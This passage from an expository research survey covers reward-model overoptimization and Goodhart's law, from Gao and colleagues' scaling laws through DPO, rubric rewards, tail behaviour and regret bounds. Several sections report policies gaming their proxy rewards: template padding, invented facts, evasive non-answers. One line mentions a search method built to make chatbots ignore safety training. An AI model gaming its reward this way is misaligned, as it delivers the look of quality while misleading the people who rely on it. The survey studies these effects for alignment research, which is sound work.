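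This affects how a peak divergence converts into a level of difficulty. Ten nats is equivalent to keeping one response in 22,000 only if all of the divergence comes from selection. A reinforcement-learning run that has moved 10 nats has usually selected less strongly than that. Likewise, the 28 nats for a one-in-a-trillion plan is a minimum, and reinforcement learning would probably need more. A later peak in nats under reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself show that the method is safer.

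### Brittle and forgiving results

The experiments leave one of the four measurements open. Gao and colleagues do not report optimizing a policy directly against the gold reward, so it is unknown whether the gain at the peak was a large or small share of the available improvement. For best-of-n, they could easily have made the comparison by scoring the same samples with the gold model and averaging the highest gold rewards. The gain does show that crude proxies were useful for mild optimization, which both sides of the dispute can accept.

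Peak divergence gives some support to each side. OpenAI's typical peak of about 10 nats in its earlier reinforcement-learning work is far below the 28-nat minimum for the trillion-to-one task, and a reward model that fails so early would not be safe to optimize hard. But larger proxy reward models peaked at higher divergences, which is some evidence for OpenAI's hope that better reward models and training methods would allow much larger divergences.

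If the formulas hold, the fall after the peak is gentle at first but eventually wipes out all of the gain and more. Stopping roughly on time therefore loses little, which favours the view that approximate values are safe under modest restraint, but the eventual loss favours value fragility. The experimenters did little analysis of what the responses were like as optimization increased, so responses beyond the peak could be anything from flawed but usable to complete nonsense.

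Larger proxy reward models gave a bigger gain, a later peak and a gentler decline. This is the most encouraging result for those who doubt that learned values are fragile, and it is what they would predict. Under reinforcement learning, even a modest reduction in β could allow much more optimization before the peak. The results would have been much better evidence for Yudkowsky's remark about mutated happiness if the proxies had improved on held-out comparisons while the peak stayed where it was.

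However, the design makes this trend look better than it would if people were the standard. Gao and colleagues point out that a synthetic gold standard gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Mistakes that the proxy and the gold model share do not appear as a gap between them. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, so part of its advantage may have come from being more like the gold model rather than closer to human judgement. This is unlikely to explain the whole trend, which also appears among proxies at least a hundred times smaller than the gold model.

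Gao and colleagues claim less than either side does. They wanted to predict how much optimization a learned reward model can safely take, and they do not discuss whether human values are fragile. They interpret the fall in β as a smooth improvement in robustness, but they also say the β term implies an unbounded loss of utility as optimization increases without limit. In their summary for the alignment community, they say the mismatch between labels and human intent, which the experiments leave out, plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI the right objective.

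## How the curve changes with more preference data and other training methods

Gao and colleagues found that training on more comparisons produced better proxies, but they had no formula for how much better. Their fitted curves also fall after the peak, but some later experiments have found no such decline. In a decline, gold reward drops while proxy reward keeps rising, so further optimization does harm, whereas in a plateau gold reward stays level and further optimization only wastes effort. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a decline as the sign of overoptimization, but adds that an exploit can also raise the proxy while leaving quality unchanged. The distinction matters for value fragility because slightly wrong values that led only to a plateau would deliver less than people hoped for, while a long enough decline could erase all the gains and leave people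 worse off than when they started.

### What more comparisons buy

Aouad and colleagues asked how much gold reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the reference policy averages at most K nats. In their mathematical model, the answer is

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is the policy's average gold reward minus the reference policy's. σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across possible responses, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. In the paper, p is a stylized measure of how well comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) limits the gain, so the constraint can be either divergence or data.

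The model draws each response's gold reward independently from a normal distribution, and the reference policy chooses among responses without regard to reward. A policy within K nats of the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). Data also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the policy can at best pick the highest-reward one of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average response.

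If p = 1 and K is large enough not to matter, the bound is 3.77σ with 600 comparisons and 5.16σ with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the bound by only about 37%.

The formula also indicates how far to optimize. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller K leaves improvement unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. Each tenfold increase in data then supports about 2.3 more nats of optimization. Going from 10 nats to 20 would take about 22,000 times as much data. With p = 1, the 28 nats required for a one-in-a-trillion plan would take roughly 720 billion comparisons. If real reward models behaved this way, collecting more comparisons would be a very expensive way to make strong optimization safe.

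However, the model assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about a similar one. Real reward models generalize, so experiments are needed to determine whether the slow growth applies to them.

To test this, the team trained proxies on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The team then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192, where the KL divergence is about 8 nats.

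For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, while lines in √M and M accounted for only 80.3% and 57.1%. When the team added realistic noise to the labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M.

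The choice between these two formulas makes little difference to a developer, because under both, each further improvement requires multiplying the dataset. Under log M, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add as much gold reward as the previous one did, and under √log M it would add 77% as much.

The fits support the shape of the formula more than the model behind it, because the team fitted each line's slope and intercept to the data. With p = 1, the 8-nat limit on best-of-n would apply to any dataset larger than about 1,500 comparisons, so the bound would stop rising at that size, but the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. The experiments used no human judgements or policy training, although the same trend appeared when the team reweighted the sampled responses to approximate the result of reinforcement learning.

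More data can help much more when the proxy is poor and optimization is mild. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the share of the gain in proxy reward that came without a matching gain in gold reward. Under best-of-64, this share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Sixteen times as much data therefore raised the gold gain per unit of proxy gain by 43%, from 0.58 to 0.83. Aouad and colleagues' bound, with p = 1, rises by only 14% over the same range. The two results are compatible because a proxy that starts far below the bound can improve faster than the bound does. But best-of-64 reaches a KL divergence of only about 3 nats, so the improvement does not show how much additional data would delay a peak in gold reward.

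### When scarce data should produce a ceiling

A step in Aouad and colleagues' proof has a consequence that they do not discuss. For the proof, they choose a particular proxy, the posterior mean. It scores each response at its expected gold reward, given the comparisons and correct beliefs about how gold rewards vary. For any policy that learns about gold reward only through those comparisons, their equation 10 then gives

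average gold reward = average proxy reward

A larger divergence budget gives the optimizer more policies to choose from and removes none, so the highest achievable proxy reward cannot fall as the budget grows. Since gold reward equals proxy reward on average, it cannot fall either. The curve rises until the optimizer has used all the information in the comparisons, then levels off. In this model, scarce data limits how high gold reward can rise, but gold reward declines only if the proxy is badly calibrated.

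Suppose a proxy gives a score of 3 to a strange type of response that appeared in none of its comparisons and whose gold reward is 0 on average. Suppose also that the best familiar response has a well-supported score of 2. A policy optimized against this proxy will eventually switch to the strange responses, and its average gold reward will fall from 2 to 0. The posterior mean scores the strange responses at 0, so a policy optimized against it will stay with the familiar one. Both proxies are fitted to the same comparisons, but the posterior mean also accounts for uncertainty about responses those comparisons don't cover.

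Ordinary reward-model training does not guarantee this calibration, because it looks for one set of scores that fits the comparisons well instead of averaging over all the sets that could be right. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured imply that their proxies were overconfident about some responses that optimization found. The equation also holds only on average, so an unlucky dataset can still mislead a policy.

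This argument is encouraging in principle for those who doubt that values are fragile. An AI that knows someone's values imperfectly need not cause harm by optimizing strongly, provided its estimates reflect its uncertainty. Those who believe values are fragile can still object that calibration is difficult, since it has to hold even for the strangest responses an optimizer can find.

### A decline without a separate reward model

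In principle, the declines could have been peculiar to optimizing one model against another. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, has no separate reward model. It starts from the penalized objective used in RLHF. For a reward r and a penalty of strength β, the policy that maximizes this objective is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Solving for r gives β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where that term cancels. It then fits the policy directly to the human comparisons, so the policy also serves as the reward model.

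In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

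As divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods, although with IPO the largest model's win rate fell little or not at all. With weak penalties, policies typically performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data and then got worse.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. These two curves differ greatly far beyond the peak, so the experiments confirm that win rates rise and then fall but leave the long-run rate of decline uncertain.

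The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference policy and began to decline almost immediately, while the larger models took longer to decline. This fits Gao and colleagues' results for larger reward models, although under DPO the policy and the reward model increase in size together.

Another result gives less support to Grace's argument that smaller errors should mean less harm. Rafailov and colleagues measured how accurately each policy's implied rewards predicted which response people preferred. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. This contrasts with the weak evidence from 2022 that held-out loss predicts how well a proxy withstands optimization.

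Rafailov and colleagues think the cause is that comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset might contain one comparison that A won against B, one that B won against A, and none involving C. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of A and B relative to each other. A policy that splits its choices evenly between A and B minimizes it, and so does one that almost always gives C and splits the rest evenly between A and B. In a toy environment with a single recorded preference, they found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

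### A decline when the proxy is a checklist

Instead of learning a proxy from comparisons, many developers now write a rubric for open-ended tasks, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model judge which criteria a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the policy on questions from a different benchmark. Both the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about twenty times as much, graded the answers. The stronger judge's score served as the gold reward.

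Gold reward fell in both subjects. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, it peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, gold reward dropped from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The table compares the highest gold score in each ordinary training run with the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject and model size | Peak gold score | Average, steps 400–600 | Loss as a share of the peak |
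|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 10% |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 17% |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18% |
| Science, 8B | 67.5% | 50.4% | 25% |
| Science, 4B | 63.2% | 41.6% | 34% |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3% | 34.4% | 32% |

The medical declines are probably somewhat overstated, because the highest of about thirty noisy measurements tends to exceed the true peak. Wang and colleagues found that taking the raw maximum creates an apparent fall of 0.09 standard deviations in simulations with no true decline. The declines in science are probably too large for such noise to explain.

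Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the stronger judge, such as being uniformly stricter, would shift the whole gold curve up or down but could not make it fall while the proxy rises. They acknowledge that a bias that changes with the policy's style could produce a fall. The judges' disagreements also ran almost entirely in one direction. At step 600, the training judge accepted 41.5% of the medical criteria in cases where the stronger judge rejected them, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Nearly every configuration was trained only once, so the exact size of each fall is uncertain.

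The study also describes responses beyond the peak, which Gao and colleagues had hardly examined. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every scientific answer reached the length limit. Yang and colleagues think the policy had learned a template for generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur across many prompts. They tried leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each step, which reduced the fall after the peak but did not prevent it.

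Even so, at step 600 the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model's scientific answers was still about two-thirds of its peak. That is a serious loss after a few hundred steps, and someone who believes values are fragile could expect it to continue. But it is much smaller than the near-total loss of value that Yudkowsky describes.

### A plateau under a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues found that the curve plateaued. They trained two policies, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, against proxy reward models built from the same two base models, with three runs for each pairing. The gold reward was the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Training lasted 600 steps and penalized divergence from the reference policy.

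"Rent", a term borrowed from economics, here means proxy reward that is not matched by gold reward. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was rent. Gold reward had stopped improving, but it finished at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. Rent made up 7% of the proxy gain at step 50 and 39% at step 600, so nearly all of the late improvement in proxy reward was rent.

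Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, but their evidence is thin. In an exploratory run with a penalty one-fifth as strong, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. But falls in the runs at standard strength ranged from zero to 0.10, so a fall of 0.067 is not unusual.

Despite the penalty, the policies also ended far from where they started, at 112 to 261 nats from their reference policies. OpenAI's earlier runs typically peaked at 10 nats. These figures are not directly comparable, because divergence accumulates over every word of a response and these responses were often hundreds of words long. Still, a plateau at this distance shows that a large divergence does not by itself imply a collapse in average quality.

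In two further runs, the team trained the Qwen policy directly on the gold reward for the same 600 steps, a comparison missing from the 2022 experiments. The policy started about 0.5 standard deviations above the average of all the starting models' outputs. Training on the Qwen proxy raised it to 1.67, and training on the gold reward raised it to 2.24, so the proxy produced about two-thirds of the improvement from direct optimization. Separate language-model judges gave similar results, preferring the proxy-trained policy to the starting model 66.6% of the time and the gold-trained policy 75.7% of the time. People who doubt that values are fragile would expect a large share like this. However, it comes from the pairing with the least rent, and the runs had equal numbers of steps rather than equal divergence.

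Large changes in particular abilities were not visible in the average gold reward. Policies trained against the Llama proxy had learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. On 300 factual questions, the Llama policy's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%, and the Qwen policy's from 41% to 21%. The Qwen proxy instead rewarded confident detail. Policies trained against it invented facts in response to at least 97% of questions about nonexistent laws, novels and other things, though the starting models had already done so for 83% and 95%.

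Average gold reward can therefore plateau when a model has almost entirely lost something people value, if the test prompts rarely call for it. Quality can even rise while a particular failure becomes more common. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a learned visual reward to train a simulated robot to open a particular drawer. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, while failures in which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9.

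## Why optimizing an imperfect reward can stop helping or start to harm

Proxy reward rose in all of these experiments, but gold reward fell in some and levelled off in others. Whether optimizing a flawed proxy keeps helping, stops helping or does harm depends largely on how common very large errors are in the proxy and whether those errors occur mainly on good or bad responses.

### Four kinds of failure

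Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. Each can affect a reward model that scores responses:

- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a reward model overrates some answers and underrates others by chance, the top-scoring answer has probably been lucky, so it is worse than its score suggests.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches responses unlike those in the training data, where the proxy's relation to quality is different. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may favour length even beyond the point where it stops helping.
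- Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may reward length, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy, for example by working out which phrases a reward model overrates and inserting them.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A developer can estimate regressional error from typical responses and allow for it. Extremal error is harder to anticipate because it appears only when optimization pushes responses outside the typical range.

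Gao and colleagues use the taxonomy to interpret the constants in their fitted curves. Proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, and α is the slope of the part of gold reward that also rises in proportion to d. They attribute the difference between the two slopes to regressional error, and β, which bends the gold reward curve downwards, mostly to extremal error. Causal errors would look much like regressional ones in their data, and they thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies. These attributions are interpretations, because the experiments did not vary each kind of error separately.

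If this interpretation is right, fresh data should help with only part of the problem. Developers can pause training, collect comparisons between the policy's latest responses, and fit a new reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a reinforcement-learning run into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final gold reward, while any loss reflected in α would remain. With four rounds, gold reward would peak at a value of d four times as large as with one round, which is sixteen times the divergence. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

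### Why noise alone cannot cause a decline

Suppose a response's proxy reward is its true value plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0. The expected true value of a response with proxy reward s is then

E[value | s] = s · Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

If both variances are 1, a response that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. This also follows from symmetry, because value and noise have the same distribution and their averages must add up to 4.

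With these variances, the response that best-of-n chooses has an average true value of 1.09 for 10 samples, 1.77 for 100, 2.29 for 1,000 and 2.72 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in samples adds less than the one before, but true value never falls. Gao and colleagues' gold reward did fall, so they conclude that either the noise had some other distribution or other kinds of Goodhart effect were present.

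Correcting for this noise can improve the choice of response only if some scores are noisier than others. If all the scores are equally noisy, halving them would make them accurate predictions, but the same response would still come top. Suppose instead that true values have variance 1, response A scores 3 with a noise variance of 1, and response B scores 4 with a noise variance of 3. The expected true value is 1.5 for A and 1 for B, so A is the better choice despite its lower score.

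A proxy can also remain useful at high scores even when it seems to fail there. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that, among responses scoring above a threshold, the correlation between score and value approaches zero as the threshold rises. With both variances equal to 1, the paper's formula gives a correlation of about 0.14 among responses that score above 10. Selecting for still higher scores would continue to raise the average true value, though a developer who examined only those responses might think the proxy worthless. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

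They also allow the error to depend on the true value, with the two jointly normal. True value still rises in proportion to the score, as long as true value varies more than the error. In any jointly normal model, expected value is a linear function of the score, so it cannot rise and then fall. It can peak only if the relation between score and value changes as scores increase.

### How one rare response can cause a decline

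*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses, where quality is the probability that a response is acceptable. The proxy reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature that has no value in itself.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
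| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Proxy reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 under the reference policy, so the proxy would look good in a test on typical responses. But the worst response, C, has the highest proxy reward.

With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy reweights each response by e^(r/λ), where r is its proxy reward, as in the derivation of DPO. Gans gives the average quality before optimization and in the limit of no penalty. The same formula gives the average quality for penalties between these extremes.

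| Penalty strength λ | KL divergence (nats) | Share of responses that are C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 7% | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.400 |

Mild optimization helps because it mostly replaces B with A. Once B has almost disappeared, the only way to gain more proxy reward is to replace A with C, which lowers quality. The same happens with best-of-n, where average quality is highest with four samples and is below the reference policy's average with 19 or more.

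In Gans's general formula, optimization changes the weight on each level of quality by two factors. One rises with quality, and the other depends on how strongly responses at that level show the spurious feature. If the feature is unrelated to quality, the second factor is the same at every level, and optimization can only raise average quality. The proxy does harm in the example because the feature is strongest in the worst response.

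### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

C's proxy reward is only slightly higher than A's, but some proxies might occasionally overrate a response enormously. In that case, the tail of the error distribution matters. An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are light-tailed.

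*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post co-written by Drake Thomas, explains why this matters. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. Because extreme values are so rare, a high total usually combines a fairly high true value with a fairly high error. When the error is heavy-tailed, a high total usually comes from a very large error.

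For example, suppose true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, while the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. An error above 10 occurs once in a thousand responses, but a true value above 10 occurs about once in 10²³. Optimization raises the average true value at first, then loses nearly all of that gain. The average is about 1.3 for responses that score above 3, about 0.3 for those above 10, and about 0.03 for those above 100.

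However, true value returns only to its starting level of 0. According to the post, if error and value are independent, optimization never makes the average outcome worse than a random choice. Independent heavy-tailed error can therefore make optimization useless but not, on average, harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws a similar distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, under which overoptimization is useless, and a strong one, under which it is harmful.

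Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extend the analysis to RLHF in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true value is light-tailed, policies that close to the reference policy cannot be much better than it. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for very high proxy reward with no substantial improvement in true value.

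They also prove that if error and value are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Their formal statement omits independence, but their discussion confirms that the theorem requires it. They find a similar split when the optimizer simply keeps every response above a threshold. True value can grow without limit if error is light-tailed and independent, but it returns to its original average if error has a sufficiently heavier tail than value.

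### Why a rare extreme reward costs so little divergence

Suppose a new policy behaves like the reference policy most of the time, but in a fraction 1/t of cases it gives a response whose proxy reward is above t. These cases add about 1 or more to the average proxy reward, however large t is. If the reference policy gives such responses with probability q, the KL divergence is roughly

(1/t) · log(1/(tq))

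The logarithm measures how much more common the extreme responses have become, and the factor 1/t reflects how rarely the policy gives them. Under a power law, the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The table gives the exact divergence for three distributions of proxy reward.

| Extreme reward t | Share of responses | KL if P(X > t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(X > t) = e^−t | KL if X is normal with variance 1 |
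|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 500 |

If the proxy reward has a heavier tail than an exponential distribution, a policy can raise its average proxy reward with very little divergence from the base policy by giving rarer and more extreme responses. If the tail is lighter, as in a normal distribution, the same gain takes more divergence as the responses become more extreme, so moderately improving many responses raises the average more for the same divergence.

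The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that training might not find one, and that proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which could allow true value to rise too. Still, if a proxy's errors were heavy-tailed, a low KL divergence would not be evidence that a policy was safe.

### Measuring the tails of real reward models

A reward model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But they may still look heavy-tailed over the range an optimizer can reach, which is what matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested for this in two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling.

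They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each reward model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, a much more realistic reference policy. They then plotted the scores against normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which measures how slowly a tail decays and settles at a steady value if the tail is heavy.

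The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were approximately normal. Starling's scores on the Llama text were also approximately normal, and the Hill estimator did not stabilize there. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama results because developers start from a trained language model rather than from random text.

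A sample of 16,000 responses contains little information about responses much rarer than one in 16,000, which corresponds to about 10 nats of selection. The team therefore also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, using a faster version of an existing algorithm. Other researchers had developed the original to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training.

The best sequence it found had a reward of only 2.24, and Llama's probability of producing it was about e^−1340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats. The paper reports a gain in average reward of 0.0257, but the calculation printed beside it gives 0.019. A missing minus sign on Llama's usual reward of 0.3329 would explain the difference. Either way the gain is tiny, and picking the highest-scoring of 630,000 ordinary Llama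 responses would raise the reward far more for the same divergence.

These results suggest that both reward models have light-tailed errors. They do not prove it, because the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences and a heavy-tailed true value could in principle offset a heavy-tailed error.

### When the error depends on the value

If the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, stronger optimization should keep improving the true value, yet Gao and colleagues measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues think this is because error and value are not independent, since responses that the proxy scores far too highly may have features that people dislike. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the public reward models.

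A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes the same point as an objection to the whole approach. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would not in a world where lifelike dummies far outnumbered people. An expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but not one written with superhuman skill at manipulation. Both proxies work in familiar conditions and fail in unfamiliar ones, so their errors are very different from added random noise.

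*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that independence fails in practice. Ambitious plans, for example, vary more in value and are also harder to evaluate. Kwa and colleagues agree, but note that their theorem about heavy-tailed rewards and KL divergence does not assume independence. The objection therefore undermines the reassuring theorem but not the alarming one.

They also show that it is not enough for errors to be light-tailed and to average zero at every level of true value. In their example, true value is normal with variance 1. The proxy is exact except for responses with true values between −1 and 1, whose scores include normal noise with variance 4. A score of 10 is then far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from one with a true value of 10, so strong selection returns mediocre responses. (The paper gives the limiting true value as 0,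 but it should be 1, because the better responses in the noisy range need less luck to reach a high score.)

A small change to this example makes optimization harmful. Suppose the noisy scores belong to poor responses, with true values between −2 and −1, and all other scores are exact. Responses that score above 2 have an average true value of about 1.6, but the average falls to 0.5 for those above 3 and −1.0 for those above 4, and stronger selection does not bring it back above zero. Gold reward would rise and then fall well below its starting point, even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased.

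Heavy tails can make dependence between error and true value more destructive. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which true value is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors tend to occur where true value is lowest. If the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x², responses that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001, close to the lowest possible. With a lighter tail, where the probability falls as 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001. A lighter tail does not always mean less harm, because the result also depends on how closely large errors are associated with low true value.

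### Which errors would make a proxy fragile

A proxy is fragile in Yudkowsky's sense only if the responses it overrates most are nearly worthless and strong optimization finds them. Dependence between the proxy's error and true value can satisfy the first condition. Heavy tails make the second more likely, because an optimizer can then gain a huge proxy reward from a few extreme responses while staying very close to the reference policy. A proxy with both properties would be the worst case, and a modest limit on KL divergence from the reference policy would offer little protection.

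The available measurements suggest that current reward models have light-tailed errors that depend on value. This supports the view that restraint can help, because a policy has to move a measurable distance before it reaches the worst errors. Those errors may still be harmful. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the high-scoring answers late in training were repetitive templates, which is a systematic failure, not random noise.

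The evidence on tails comes from two reward models that are small by current standards and score short texts. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed, as many real-world quantities are, including financial returns. A developer could cap a stock-trading AI's reward to keep a single huge error from dominating, but the AI would then have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

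## Whether a small error in a reward can be proved harmless

Experiments show what happened with particular proxies, but before optimizing a policy hard, a developer would like a guarantee that the policy will earn almost as much true reward as the best possible policy if the proxy is close enough to the true reward. Researchers call the shortfall regret. The developer needs a measure of closeness that ensures low regret and can be checked for a real reward model, and it is hard to find one that does both.

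### Average error and worst-case error

The simplest guarantee limits the largest error anywhere. Suppose an outcome's proxy reward and its true value never differ by more than ε. Let A be the truly best outcome and B the outcome with the highest proxy reward. Then

value(B) ≥ proxy(B) − ε ≥ proxy(A) − ε ≥ value(A) − 2ε

so even unlimited optimization costs at most 2ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, a largest error of 0.01 means a loss of at most 0.02. Under this condition, Grace is right that smaller errors mean less harm.

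Reward-model training reduces the average error on a sample, which does not guarantee a small error on every response. A proxy could be exact for 999,999 responses out of a million and give its highest score to the worst one. Its average error would be at most one millionth of the reward range, yet an unrestrained optimizer would always return the worst response. A developer who checks N randomly chosen responses and finds no errors can be 95% confident that errors affect fewer than about 3/N of all responses, but learns nothing about how large those errors are.

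A low average error can be proved harmless if the optimized policy stays close to the responses on which the developer measured the error. Best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so it can multiply the average error by at most n. This bound is reassuring for 16 samples but useless for 60,000. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem with a similar condition. It shows that a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail, but one trained on a deliberately pessimistic fit succeeds if the preference data cover the relevant responses.

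The choice of distance measure also matters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that two reward functions can be close in L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, and still rank policies in opposite orders. For example, one function might assign two outcomes rewards of 0.01 and 0, while the other assigns them 0 and 0.01. The distance between the functions is only about 0.014, but optimizing either one earns zero reward under the other.

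*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a better distance between reward functions, called EPIC, and proved that it gives an upper bound on regret. *STARC* (2023) introduced a family of distances that give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low regret. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that EPIC gives neither bound by that standard. To use such a guarantee in practice, a developer must know how far the proxy is from the true reward, and human comparisons give little information about responses unlike those that people compared.

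Small errors can also add up over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that is correct everywhere except at one stepping stone towards the goal, which it rewards slightly. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but an agent can reach it only once in 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy gives 5 per step for waiting at the stepping stone, which has no value in itself, the agent maximizes its proxy reward by never leaving. The error is only 5% of the reward for the goal, but it recurs at every step. The limit of 2ε therefore holds only if ε bounds the error in the value of a whole course of action, and a small error in each step's reward does not guarantee that.

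### When a test allows rare disagreements

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a paper from the research group Dovetail, study what happens when an agent passes a test of closeness and then optimizes the world without limit. They define an optimizer as any procedure that takes a value function, an initial probability for each state of the world and a level of power k, and returns new probabilities. It must meet these conditions:

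- At k = 0, the probabilities stay as they were.
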